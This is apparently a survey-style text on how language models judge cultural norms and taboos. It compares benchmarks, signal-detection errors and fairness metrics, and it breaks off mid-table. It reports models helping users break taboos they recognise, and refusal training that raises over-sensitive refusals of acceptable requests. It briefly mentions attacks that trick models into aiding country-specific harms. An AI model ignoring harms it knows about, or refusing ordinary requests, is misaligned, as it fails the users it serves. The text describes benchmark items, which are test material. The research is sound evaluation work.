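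The comparison was slightly unfair to the participants, because they gave their own ratings while the models estimated the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would score worse for saying so, even if they knew that most people disagree. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up, removes this mismatch by having 320 people estimate the American norms too. The models still clearly did better than the average person.

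GPT-5's average error was 0.81 points on the American scale, or 9% of the scale's length. Across the 90 societies, the average error was 0.87 points, or 17% of a scale little more than half as long. Some of this difference must come from differences in the scenarios and from noisier averages in small national samples, but compression probably contributes.

The American errors don't lean clearly towards strictness or leniency. Of GPT-4.5's ten largest, six were too lenient and four too strict. Some errors have little to do with strictness. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4, probably because people were thinking of hymns and prayers and the model's rating reflected reading something like a novel. All four models rated kissing at the movies too leniently, which Strimling and colleagues tentatively attribute to romantic scenes in films and books.

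Ten errors out of 555 are too few to show whether models are stricter or more lenient than people overall, and the published results don't include the average signed difference between the models' estimates and people's ratings. The results do show that ranking behaviours and getting the level right are separate skills. GPT-5's estimates correlated slightly better with people's ratings than GPT-4.5's did, but were further from those ratings on average.

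### Wrongness and punishment

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, also studied American norms, but only with scenarios in which somebody breaks one. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 such scenarios from Reddit. Human raters judged the behaviour morally wrong in 73% of them, and their ratings did not depend on the offender's gender.

The three open models, whose weights anyone can download, overestimated how wrong the behaviour was. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the human ratings, while Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated it. A Claude model was also the least strict of the four in the 90-society comparison. Two results are not enough to establish that Claude models are generally less strict, but they suggest that strictness depends partly on the developer and that "models are too strict" is too broad a claim.

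The models' errors were more consistent when Rai and colleagues asked what other people would do about the offence. Human raters expected strangers to do nothing 60% of the time, compared with 38% for acquaintances and coworkers and 22% for family and close friends. The models predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

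Rai and colleagues add that people also tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If the human raters did so here, the models exaggerated an expectation that was already too harsh.

A community's reaction is part of what distinguishes a taboo from bad manners, so a model that predicts a confrontation over every lapse may label behaviour taboo when it is only impolite. Rai and colleagues did not test this.

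NormReact also gives a real example of similar F1 scores hiding opposite errors. In predicting whether strangers would feel emotions such as anger or disgust towards the offender, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73 (F1 about 0.76), while Llama 4 Scout had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.96 (F1 about 0.80). Recall divided by precision gives the number of predicted cases for each real one. This was 0.91 for Claude and 1.39 for Llama, so Claude predicted about 9% too few cases of these emotions and Llama about 39% too many.

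### Direct questions about taboos

Ratings of appropriateness measure taboos only indirectly. The green hat study by He and colleagues tested taboos directly, using CulShield, a benchmark of 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. GPT-4o extracted candidate taboos from websites, many of them travel guides and blogs. The researchers kept a candidate if an authoritative source stated it or if at least two statements agreed, and three experts checked the result.

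CulShield has 6,889 direct questions about real taboos, and the miss rate is the share of these that a model gets wrong. Another 4,547 questions move the behaviour to a country where it is supposed to be acceptable. These give the false-alarm rate, which CulShield calls the over-sensitivity rate. The table gives the miss rate first and the false-alarm rate second, in per cent.

| Model | English | Chinese | Spanish |
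|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.1 / 10.8 | 28.6 / 12.8 | 22.9 / 9.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.9 / 19.7 | 22.9 / 29.6 | 20.5 / 21.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 23.7 / 13.2 | 24.2 / 19.1 | 27.1 / 15.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 29.3 / 15.8 | 25.6 / 26.0 | 32.5 / 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 30.1 / 13.9 | 29.7 / 22.1 | 32.7 / 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 36.8 / 17.4 | 33.9 / 25.1 | 38.6 / 22.6 |
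| Gemma3-12B | 23.4 / 20.7 | 25.3 / 24.3 | 23.5 / 25.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 24.6 / 22.7 | 33.2 / 40.5 | 25.2 / 28.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.8 / 29.3 | 37.3 / 39.3 | 35.1 / 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3-8B) | 34.9 / 22.9 | 33.8 / 29.6 | 41.2 / 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama-8B) | 42.6 / 36.3 | 40.7 / 36.1 | 41.1 / 38.1 |
| PolyLM-13B | 54.7 / 41.7 | 48.0 / 48.4 | 50.1 / 47.0 |

In English, all 12 models missed taboos at a higher rate than they raised false alarms. The gap ranges from 2 percentage points for Apertus-8B to 19 for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. The false-alarm rate is the higher of the two for five models in Chinese and four in Spanish, though some of these differences are tiny.

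The language of the question can change the direction of a model's errors. GPT-4o-mini identified about the same share of taboos in English and Chinese, but it flagged far more acceptable behaviour as taboo in Chinese. Its signal detection criterion *c* moved from about 0.07 in English to −0.10 in Chinese, from a very slight bias against calling something taboo to a slight bias towards it. Its sensitivity *d′* also fell, from about 1.56 to 1.28.

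Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards answering "acceptable" in all three languages. In English its sensitivity was about 1.79 and its criterion about 0.34, similar to GPT-4o's on the Iranian norms. PolyLM-13B could barely tell taboos from acceptable behaviour. For both sizes of Qwen3, reasoning reduced both misses and false alarms in every language, so it improved the model's judgement rather than just making it more or less cautious.

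The false-alarm rates depend on labels that came mostly from other language models. He and colleagues replaced the country in each question with a random one, and three models, including GPT-4o, judged whether the behaviour was acceptable there. The researchers consulted a human expert or dropped the question only if the three disagreed. If all three tend to miss local taboos, some of the "acceptable" behaviours are really taboo, and a model that correctly labels them taboo is charged with a false alarm. But questions on which three models agree are likely to be easy for similar models, which would lower the false-alarm rate. The small gaps in the table could therefore result from the labelling method, but Gemini's are probably too large for that.

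These figures cover only direct questions about taboos, and the same models did much worse when the taboo was hidden in an ordinary request.

### Recognising breaches of etiquette

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, found a similar lean towards approval. They had GPT-4 Turbo turn etiquette advice for 75 countries into 2,633 short scenes. The character follows the local norm in some scenes and breaks it in others, and the rest are neutral. In one scene, a dinner guest eats everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. This breaks a norm in Egypt, where guests should leave a little.

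The models had to decide whether the behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. They were better at recognising acceptable behaviour than unacceptable behaviour, and they also did poorly on neutral scenes. Rao and colleagues tried prompts that named the country, added a general value such as respect for the host, or stated the relevant rule. Even when the prompt stated the rule, the best models got less than 82% right.

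Two graduate students who saw the same rules got 95.6% right. They also did worst on breaches of norms, getting 92% right, compared with 96% for scenes where the character follows the norm. Breaches may therefore be a little harder for anyone to recognise.

When the rule is in the prompt, missing knowledge can't explain a model's error. Rao and colleagues suspect the cause is a tendency to agree. Answering "yes" to their question means approving of the behaviour, as it does in the Iranian scenes of DivanBench and in CulShield's examples ("Can one give...?"). Asking half of the questions the other way round ("Is this forbidden?") would show how many of the misses come from a tendency to say "yes".

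### Older models and contested moral topics

The most lenient results come from small, mostly older models on topics such as divorce, euthanasia and political violence. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared five such models, including two versions of GPT-2, with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether such acts are justifiable. On a scale from −1 (never) to +1 (always), people averaged −0.58 and the models between +0.10 and +0.47. On eight topics from a Pew Research Center survey, people averaged −0.24 and the models between +0.16 and +0.25.

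These models' apparent approval of things that most of the world condemns is inferred from word probabilities, not from ratings the models gave. The researchers compared the probability that a model assigned to a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with the probability of the same sentence with "never" instead of "always". They repeated this with four other pairs of words, such as "right" and "wrong", and averaged the differences. If a model assigns "right" a higher probability than "wrong" at the end of almost any sentence, it will look lenient about everything.

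The small differences between countries fit this explanation. On the World Values Survey topics, the variance of the models' scores was between 0.004 and 0.021, compared with 0.075 for people. The name of the country hardly affected the models' scores, so the scores may reflect English word frequencies more than moral views.

The way the survey was processed also made people look slightly stricter than they were. The researchers recorded missing answers as 0 on a scale from 1 to 10, so refusing to answer counted as harsher than "never justifiable". If 5% of answers were missing and the others averaged 3, this would lower the final score by about 0.03, which is far too little to explain the gap.

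A companion study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 models on the same two surveys and found that results varied widely between models. Correlations with the World Values Survey were 0.47 to 0.54 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, close to zero for many older or smaller models, and −0.33 for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

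The comparison between generations is partly a comparison of methods, because the OpenAI chat models gave numerical ratings while the others were again scored from word probabilities. But method can't explain the whole difference, since Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma reached 0.44 on word probabilities.

This study reports the size of the errors but not their direction. On average, the errors were largest for political violence, suicide and stealing. Where people almost everywhere condemn an act, their ratings are close to the bottom of the scale, so a large error must mean that the model is too lenient. The models' scores didn't fall nearly as far as people's ratings did, though this probably doesn't reflect any particular tolerance for theft.

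### Blaming the narrator

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, also seem to have found some models stricter than people, this time in judging relationship disputes. They used 131 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The average human score was 3 on a scale from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are), because the researchers had picked disputes that divided the human judges. GPT-4o averaged 2.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick also blamed the poster more than people did, but Qwen3-235B did not.

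GPT-4o's gap of 0.14 points is small, at 3.5% of the length of the scale. It reflects a difference in how blame is divided rather than strictness in the usual sense, because on this scale, putting more blame on the narrator automatically puts less on the narrator's partner or friend. The result therefore doesn't conflict with findings that models are too lenient overall.

### How an over-strict model can still miss taboos

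One model could produce both the 90-society results and the yes-or-no results, although the conflict between them looks more serious. For example, people around the world might rate a behaviour +0.8 on average, while people in one society find it shameful and rate it −0.6. A model that reproduces a quarter of this 1.4-point difference and is 0.3 points too strict on average will estimate 0.8 − 0.35 − 0.3 = +0.15, and so miss the taboo despite being too strict overall.

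The same model makes the opposite error when most of the world dislikes a behaviour but one society accepts it. If the world average is −0.5 and the society's rating is +0.6, the model will estimate about −0.53, a false alarm. It will rarely miss a taboo that nearly everyone shares. The choice of test items therefore strongly affects which error a study finds. CulShield tests taboos that differ between countries, such as the green hat, and many of the Iranian norms are specific to Iran, so both tests are good at exposing misses.

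The average offset between model and human ratings includes every behaviour, even the many that nobody would call taboo. Lowering all ratings by 0.3 creates new "taboo" answers only for behaviours that were less than 0.3 above the cut-off. If few behaviours are that close, a model's ratings can be clearly too strict without producing many false "taboo" answers.

The answer format probably explains much of the remaining difference, since a model that has to give a number can't simply say "yes". The Gemini results are consistent with this: Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards approval on CulShield's yes-or-no questions, while the later Gemini 3.1 Pro rated behaviour 0.44 points too strictly.

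That comparison used two versions of the model as well as two tasks, so the training may also have differed. Model generation certainly matters for the survey results from GPT-2 and its contemporaries, which are weak evidence about current models. It explains the more recent disagreements less well, because GPT-5.4 was stricter than GPT-5, and Claude and GPT models from the same period differed from each other. A cleaner test would ask one model to rate each behaviour in a single set and to answer yes or no to both "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this taboo?".

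## Do models act on the taboos they know?

People about to break a taboo usually ask for help with a plan that involves it, such as choosing a gift or planning a dinner, and seldom ask whether anything in the plan is taboo. He et al. tested models on both kinds of question and found that a model that recognises a taboo when asked directly will usually still help someone break it.

Someone who asks for help picking out a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend has already decided that the gift is acceptable. To respond well, a model has to recall the Chinese taboo against giving green hats without being prompted, give the taboo more weight than the request, and tell the user about it. A model can fail at any of these steps and still answer correctly when asked directly whether the gift is taboo.

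### Disguising a taboo

GPT-4o wrote CulShield's disguised requests, with instructions to produce five per taboo that would push a model to break the taboo or play it down. Each request had to sound ordinary, name the country, involve the forbidden behaviour and not be a yes-or-no question. If the taboo applied only in public or only to men, the request had to include that condition. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B then judged whether each request really challenged the taboo, and people reviewed the results. Five requests for each of 2,021 taboos would make about 10,100, of which 4,415 were kept.

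Some requests may be less innocent than the one about the hat. GPT-4o's instructions included examples based on Spain's ban on smoking in public places. One is a request for a story about two people smoking together in a café, and the request itself breaks no taboo. Another is an open request for ways to get around the ban.

The reviewers also had instructions to delete any request that did not lead a model to break the taboo. This raises the violation rates, so the rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary users get bad advice.

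### What counts as a violation

GPT-4o also judged the answers. An answer counted as a violation if it fulfilled the request and broke the taboo, even with a mild warning, or if it avoided the forbidden behaviour without pointing out the problem. Suggesting a blue hat without explanation would therefore count as a violation, although it would spare the friend the insult. To pass, a model had to refuse or discuss only the risks. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.85), so the strictness of the rule is a bigger concern than how GPT-4o applied it.

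The table compares miss rates on the direct questions with violation rates on the disguised requests, for eight of the 12 models.

| Model | Direct questions wrong, English | Violations, English | Violations, Chinese | Violations, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLM-13B | 54.7% | 92.2% | 91.1% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.1% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 23.4% | 81.8% | 78.1% | 68.1% |
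| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 29.3% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.9% | 71.4% | 77.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 30.1% | 69.4% | 69.5% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3-8B) | 34.9% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 23.7% | 67.0% | 68.8% | 63.7% |

The violation rates for all 12 models lie between 63.1% and 92.2%. (He and colleagues give the lower end as 63.7% in their text, overlooking DeepSeek-R1's result in Spanish.) Reasoning lowered the violation rates of both Qwen3 models by 5 to 10 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-alarm rate on direct questions but one of the highest violation rates.

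Models that knew more taboos did not generally violate fewer of them. In English, the correlation between accuracy on direct questions and violations is almost exactly zero across 11 models, excluding PolyLM-13B, which did badly on both tests.

### Known but ignored

For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues compared results on the two tests taboo by taboo. The last two columns below are calculated from their published shares.

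| Model and language | Knew the taboo but broke it | Knew it and respected it | Violation rate when known | Violation rate when not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 68.2% | 27.2% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 75.9% | 22.1% | 77% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Spanish | 64.0% | 32.3% | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 63.2% | 28.9% | 69% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 48.5% | 43.6% | 53% | 51% |
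| Qwen3-8B, Spanish | 61.4% | 31.1% | 66% | 52% |

The models knew the taboo but ignored it in 48.5% to 75.9% of cases. They were about as likely to break a taboo they knew as one they didn't, and sometimes more likely. Taboos the models didn't know make up only 2% to 8% of the total, so the differences between the last two columns may be due to chance.

However, the standard for counting a taboo as known seems lenient. These shares imply that 95% of the taboos counted as known for GPT-4o-mini in English, but it answered only 76% of the direct questions correctly. CulShield has about 3.4 direct questions per taboo, so one correct answer may have been enough. Under a stricter standard, some of the ignored taboos would count as unknown instead.

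Both models are also small and now well behind the strongest ones.

### Newer models and buried details

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 cultural sensitivities from ten countries. One sensitivity, from Türkiye, is that throwing away bread is disrespectful. The benchmark tests each sensitivity with a short message, in which the speaker plans to do something without realising it is offensive. It also uses five longer scenarios, in which the same plan is a minor detail of a bigger task, such as working out a budget or an itinerary.

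Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash screened them, and two native speakers from each country chose the final ones. A model succeeded if its answer showed it had recognised the problem. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of a sample of 350.

| Model | Recognised in a short message | Recognised in a longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% |
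| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% |
| **Average** | **83.2%** | **49.9%** |

Most of these models warn about a taboo behaviour without being asked when it is the whole of a short message, but they often fail to when it is a detail of a longer task. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did almost equally well on the short messages but were 39 points apart on the longer tasks. Choi and colleagues caution that the two versions also differ in length and framing, so the drop may have several causes.

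CulShield's request about the green hat resembles the short messages, but the models tested in CulShield failed on most such requests. The difference is probably due partly to newer models and partly to scoring. If a model briefly warns the user and then helps anyway, Choi and colleagues count the response as a success, while He and colleagues count it as a violation.

The models did worst on gift-giving and symbolic taboos, such as unlucky numbers and colours. They recognised 31.5% of these in the longer tasks, compared with 56.3% of legal sensitivities, which are more often written down. They recognised 69.5% of American sensitivities but 37.7% of Indian ones.

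Every scenario contains a real sensitivity, so a model that warned users about everything would score 100%. The results therefore measure misses but not false alarms.

### Violations in advice and conversation

*XL-SafetyBench* records whether a model mentions a problem, but not whether its advice would cause one. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) examined the advice. They generated 40 prompts for each etiquette norm they took from NormAd, combining four kinds of request, five ways of involving the norm, and versions with and without the country's name. In some prompts the user challenges the norm, in others the norm is relevant but unmentioned, and in a control group it is irrelevant.

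One model judge identified the norms that applied to a prompt, and a second decided whether the answer broke them. For norms between people, such as table manners, an answer counted as a violation only if it encouraged, validated or justified breaking the norm. When the prompt didn't name the country, the violation rate was 22% for Gemini 2 Flash, 15% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Naming the country didn't reliably reduce violations. It lowered Gemini's rate to 16%, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's to 7%.

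Cheng and colleagues also measured breaches of norms for how an AI system should treat its user, such as politeness, and found rates between 5% and 23%.

All of these rates are far below CulShield's, as expected given the milder norms, the narrower definition of a violation, and prompts that were not selected for making models fail. The rates are also rough estimates, because each model answered each prompt only once and human experts did not validate the judges.

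*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole conversations in which GPT-5 mini plays users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions who gradually reveal their situation. The assistant receives only the chat, not the relevant taboos. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is negotiating with a hotel over a wedding tea ceremony. The hidden taboos include burning incense indoors at the banquet and holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month.

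GPT-5 mini also judged the conversations. Across 18 models, the assistant avoided every hidden hazard in between 68.4% (Mistral Small) and 91.0% (GPT-5.4) of conversations. Some of the hazards, such as recommending a bribe, have little to do with culture, so taboos account for only part of the failures.

GPT-5.4 did much better here than in the buried scenarios, where it recognised 64.4% of the problems. The two results are compatible because a model can avoid breaking a taboo without mentioning it. An assistant that never suggests the seventh lunar month for the wedding does no harm, whether or not it could explain why the date would be bad.

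### Why knowledge may go unused

*AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible explanation: models learn facts about particular cultures from the text they are first trained on, while later safety training teaches a general restraint that makes little use of those facts.

Researchers tested whether models respect the customs they know about, using 4,800 descriptions of customs from 22 countries. For each one, a model answered five factual questions and five prompts that invited it to disparage the custom. Llama3.1-8B got 86.6% of the factual questions right, but its answers to the hostile prompts scored only 55.6 out of 100 for respect. For all three models in the main results, the correlation between knowledge of a custom and respect for it was close to zero.

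This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the models knew most of the customs, so there was little variation in knowledge that could correlate with respect. Disparaging a custom is also different from helping someone break a taboo.

Kang and colleagues then trained Llama3.1-8B to prefer respectful answers that used relevant cultural knowledge over offensive or generic ones. The respect score rose by 12 points, and factual accuracy hardly changed. The training examples covered only Chinese customs, but the score rose by 14.7 points for Japan and 11.3 for Saudi Arabia. New facts about China can't explain those gains, so either the model began to use information about other countries from its earlier training, or it learned a more respectful tone that raised scores regardless of country.

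*XL-SafetyBench* also suggests that general restraint and cultural awareness are separate skills. In a second test, Choi and colleagues tried to trick models into helping with crimes and other serious harms specific to each country. These attacks succeeded less often against Grok 4.20 (30.6%) than against GPT-5.4 (47.1%), even though Grok detected far fewer cultural problems.

### Training models to refuse

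He et al. tried to close the gap by training models on a new set of disguised requests. GPT-4o wrote the example answers, each with a refusal, an explanation of the taboo and an alternative, such as a hat in another colour.

Training Qwen3-8B on these examples alone cut its violation rate from 67.5% to 22.0%. But its accuracy on direct questions fell from 75.6% to 69.0%, which He and colleagues attribute to over-sensitivity.

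This explanation works only if "accuracy" includes questions about acceptable behaviour. An over-sensitive model would do better on questions about real taboos, because the right answer is always that the behaviour is taboo. The accuracy figure probably includes both kinds of question, since pooling Qwen3-8B's earlier results on the two gives about 76%, close to the 75.6% reported before training.

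On that assumption, the fall means about 755 extra errors. If all of them were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have risen from 14% to just over 30%. He and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate after training, so the true increase is unknown. Some of the errors may also come from the answer format, because the scoring depends on finding a "yes" or "no", and a model trained only to refuse and explain might not give one.

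The next version of the training set added material from the World Values Survey. It had 658 disguised requests, 2,432 survey items and 24 direct questions about taboos. In a typical survey item, the model is told that it knows China well and must rate from 1 to 10 how much it agrees that knowing about science is unimportant in daily life.

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Violations before | Violations after |
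|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6% | 78.1% | 67.5% | 23.3% |
| Chinese | 72.2% | 75.4% | 70.7% | 27.3% |
| Spanish | 73.0% | 72.3% | 65.0% | 39.5% |

In English, the mixed training kept nearly all of the reduction in violations and removed the loss of accuracy. He and colleagues credit the values in the survey, citing a psychological theory that links attitudes to behaviour. The result may have a simpler cause, since nearly four fifths of the examples now called for an ordinary answer instead of a refusal, and the 24 direct questions gave the model practice at answering yes or no. Training on the same amount of material unrelated to culture would show whether the survey's content mattered.

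### How fewer misses can mean more false alarms

If every training example contains a taboo and ends in a refusal, a model can fit the examples equally well by learning the taboos or by learning to refuse any request that mentions a foreign country and a gift. Learning the second rule makes it refuse more often without making it better at telling taboo gifts from acceptable ones (in signal detection terms, it lowers the criterion without improving sensitivity).

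On direct questions in English, Qwen3-8B missed 30% of taboos and wrongly flagged 14% of acceptable behaviours before training, which gives a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.61. If training only lowered the model's criterion for flagging taboos until misses fell to 10%, false alarms would rise to about 37%. Among 1,000 requests, 50 of which involved a taboo, the model would miss 10 fewer taboos but wrongly flag about 220 more acceptable requests.

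The violation rate doesn't measure this problem, because a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. A better test would pair each disguised request with a similar request that is acceptable, such as one for help choosing a green hat for a Saudi friend.

### Does it matter who is acting?

None of these studies shows whether models help women to break a taboo more often than they help men, or students more often than teachers. Choi and colleagues break their results down by country and type of sensitivity, He and colleagues by country and language, and Cheng and colleagues by country, type of request and situation. CulShield includes taboos that bind only men or only one ethnic group, so results for those taboos could be reported separately.

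*CultureConverse* comes closest, because it varies the gender, age and identity of the user, who is usually also the person acting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of GPT-5 mini's help differed by only 0.011 points between men and women, but by up to 0.165 points between identities, with lower scores for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia.

These scores combine helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so they are not violation rates. The assistant also never saw the user's profile, so it could not respond to the user's gender unless the conversation hinted at it. The tiny gap between genders is therefore weak evidence of what the assistant would do if it knew. The gap between identities is also hard to interpret, because a Tamil Hindu user and a Chinese Buddhist user bring different customs and taboos to the conversation.

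Whether a model acts on a taboo may also depend on how closely the user follows their culture's norms. *CCBENCH* (2026) tested models on health questions from simulated users, including Afghan, Nepali and Māori ones, who only hinted at their attitude to local norms. The models did well at leaving those norms out for users who seemed to avoid them, but rarely adapted their answers for users who seemed to follow them. Users who follow the norms would therefore be more likely to get advice that ignores a taboo they care about.

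## How can an error be traced to a demographic attribute?

The Iranian study's lists of groups can't show that a person's gender or religion caused the model's errors. A test may include more behaviours, more taboos or harder cases for some groups than for others, and attributes such as being female, Muslim and unmarried often occur together.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) sorted by topic 245 errors that models made in detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Of the 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist, 35 gave religious advice, such as rules about women's dress. Bazaid and Zubiaga warn that these counts don't show how often the models misjudged each kind of comment, because they sorted only the errors.

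### Harder items and overlapping attributes

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show how a model can appear biased against a group because the test sentences about that group are harder to classify. They tested four models on HateCheck, a set of short sentences for testing hate-speech detectors. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes these for only some groups. On 96 harmless sentences that were identical except for the group's name, the false-alarm rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people than for other groups, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.8.

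Overlapping attributes can create a gap in error rates between groups even when all the behaviours are equally hard to judge. Suppose that a model wrongly flags 20% of acceptable behaviour by Muslims and 5% by everyone else, regardless of gender. If 80 of the 100 women in a test are Muslim but only 20 of the 100 men are, the model will make 17 false alarms about women and 8 about men, solely because more of the women are Muslim.

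In the Iranian dataset, the entry about getting a father's consent to marry has the attributes "female; muslim; unmarried", so one error on it would count toward all three groups.

### Error rates with confidence intervals

Comparing false-alarm and miss rates instead of counts removes the effects of each group's size and its share of taboos. Each rate needs a confidence interval because many groups are small.

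Suppose that a model makes 8 false alarms on 40 acceptable behaviours by women, a rate of 20%. The Wilson interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* behaviours is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 10.5% to 34.8%. This barely excludes 9.1%, the overall false-alarm rate in the Iranian study's analysed run. With seven false alarms instead of eight, the interval would start at 8.7% and the evidence of a difference would be gone.

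The textbook interval, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), runs from 7.6% to 32.4% and so includes 9.1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using this interval on small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% textbook intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a group has no errors. After 0 false alarms in 10 behaviours, it gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the model never raises a false alarm, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method.

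Both formulas assume that the behaviours are independent. But five entries about phones in class are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the rule will probably get them all wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests with related questions, even the usual correction for clustering gave unreliable intervals.

Checking more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will have a high false-alarm rate by chance. If the true false-alarm rate for women were 9.1%, the chance of 8 or more false alarms in 40 behaviours would be about 2.6%. If a researcher checked ten groups of this size, all with that true rate, the chance that at least one had that many false alarms would be about 23%. A researcher who reports only the worst group will therefore often report noise.

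### Adding up the gaps between groups

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to summarise the gaps for all groups in two numbers. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google company, on a toxic-comment detector that gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of all comments, and the detector had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

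Their two measures are

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR is the overall false-alarm rate, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing one identity term, *t*, such as "gay" or "Muslim". FNR and FNRₜ are the matching miss rates. Both sums run over all the terms and equal 0 when a model has equal rates for every term.

In the earlier invented test, the false-alarm rate was 23% for women, 3% for men and 13% overall, so the first measure is 10 + 10 = 20 percentage points. The corresponding miss rates of 20%, 40% and 30% also give 20 points. Both measures show that the model's error rates differ by gender, but because they use absolute values, they don't show that it over-predicts taboos for women and under-predicts them for men. A researcher needs to report each group's difference with its sign to show the direction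 of the error.

Chance also inflates the sums, especially when there are many small groups. If ten groups had 40 acceptable behaviours each and the same underlying false-alarm rate of 9.1%, the false positive equality difference would still average roughly 35 points. Dixon and colleagues largely avoided this by generating 77,000 test sentences from templates, about 1,500 for each of their 51 terms.

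The measures also depend on the cut-off score above which a comment counts as toxic. Dixon and colleagues used the cut-off at which the overall false-alarm and miss rates were equal. A later paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), uses measures that need no cut-off. One checks whether harmless comments about a group receive lower scores than toxic comments that don't mention it. A chatbot that only answers "taboo" or "not taboo" gives no scores to rank, so the best substitute is to repeat the test with several prompts.

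*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the error rate for a combination of attributes with the rate for each attribute alone and reports the larger gap. Applied to taboos, this method would compare Muslim women with women in general and with Muslims in general. It can reveal errors that neither attribute shows separately, but a gap might also arise because the behaviours described for Muslim women are harder to judge.

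### Changing one attribute at a time

A counterfactual swap can trace an error to a demographic attribute because it changes the group named in a sentence while keeping the behaviour the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that a toxicity detector rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%.

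Swapping a demographic attribute and comparing error rates across groups can give opposite results. Suppose every entry about women concerns clothing and every entry about men concerns work. A model could be equally accurate for both groups and still change its answer whenever someone swaps the gender. A model that doesn't use gender would give the same answers after every swap, but it would make more errors about women if it were less accurate on clothing than on work.

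When a swap covers several groups, Wang and Song measure each group's excess error. For each sentence, they score the model's answer for the group as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, subtract the average score for the other groups on the same sentence, and average these differences over all sentences. Only the group's name varies, so the difference can't come from one group having harder sentences.

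The standard test for two groups is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs where the model's answers differ. Suppose 200 behaviours are acceptable for both women and men, and the model calls 10 of them taboo for both, 18 taboo only for women and 6 taboo only for men.

| | Taboo for a man | Not taboo for a man |
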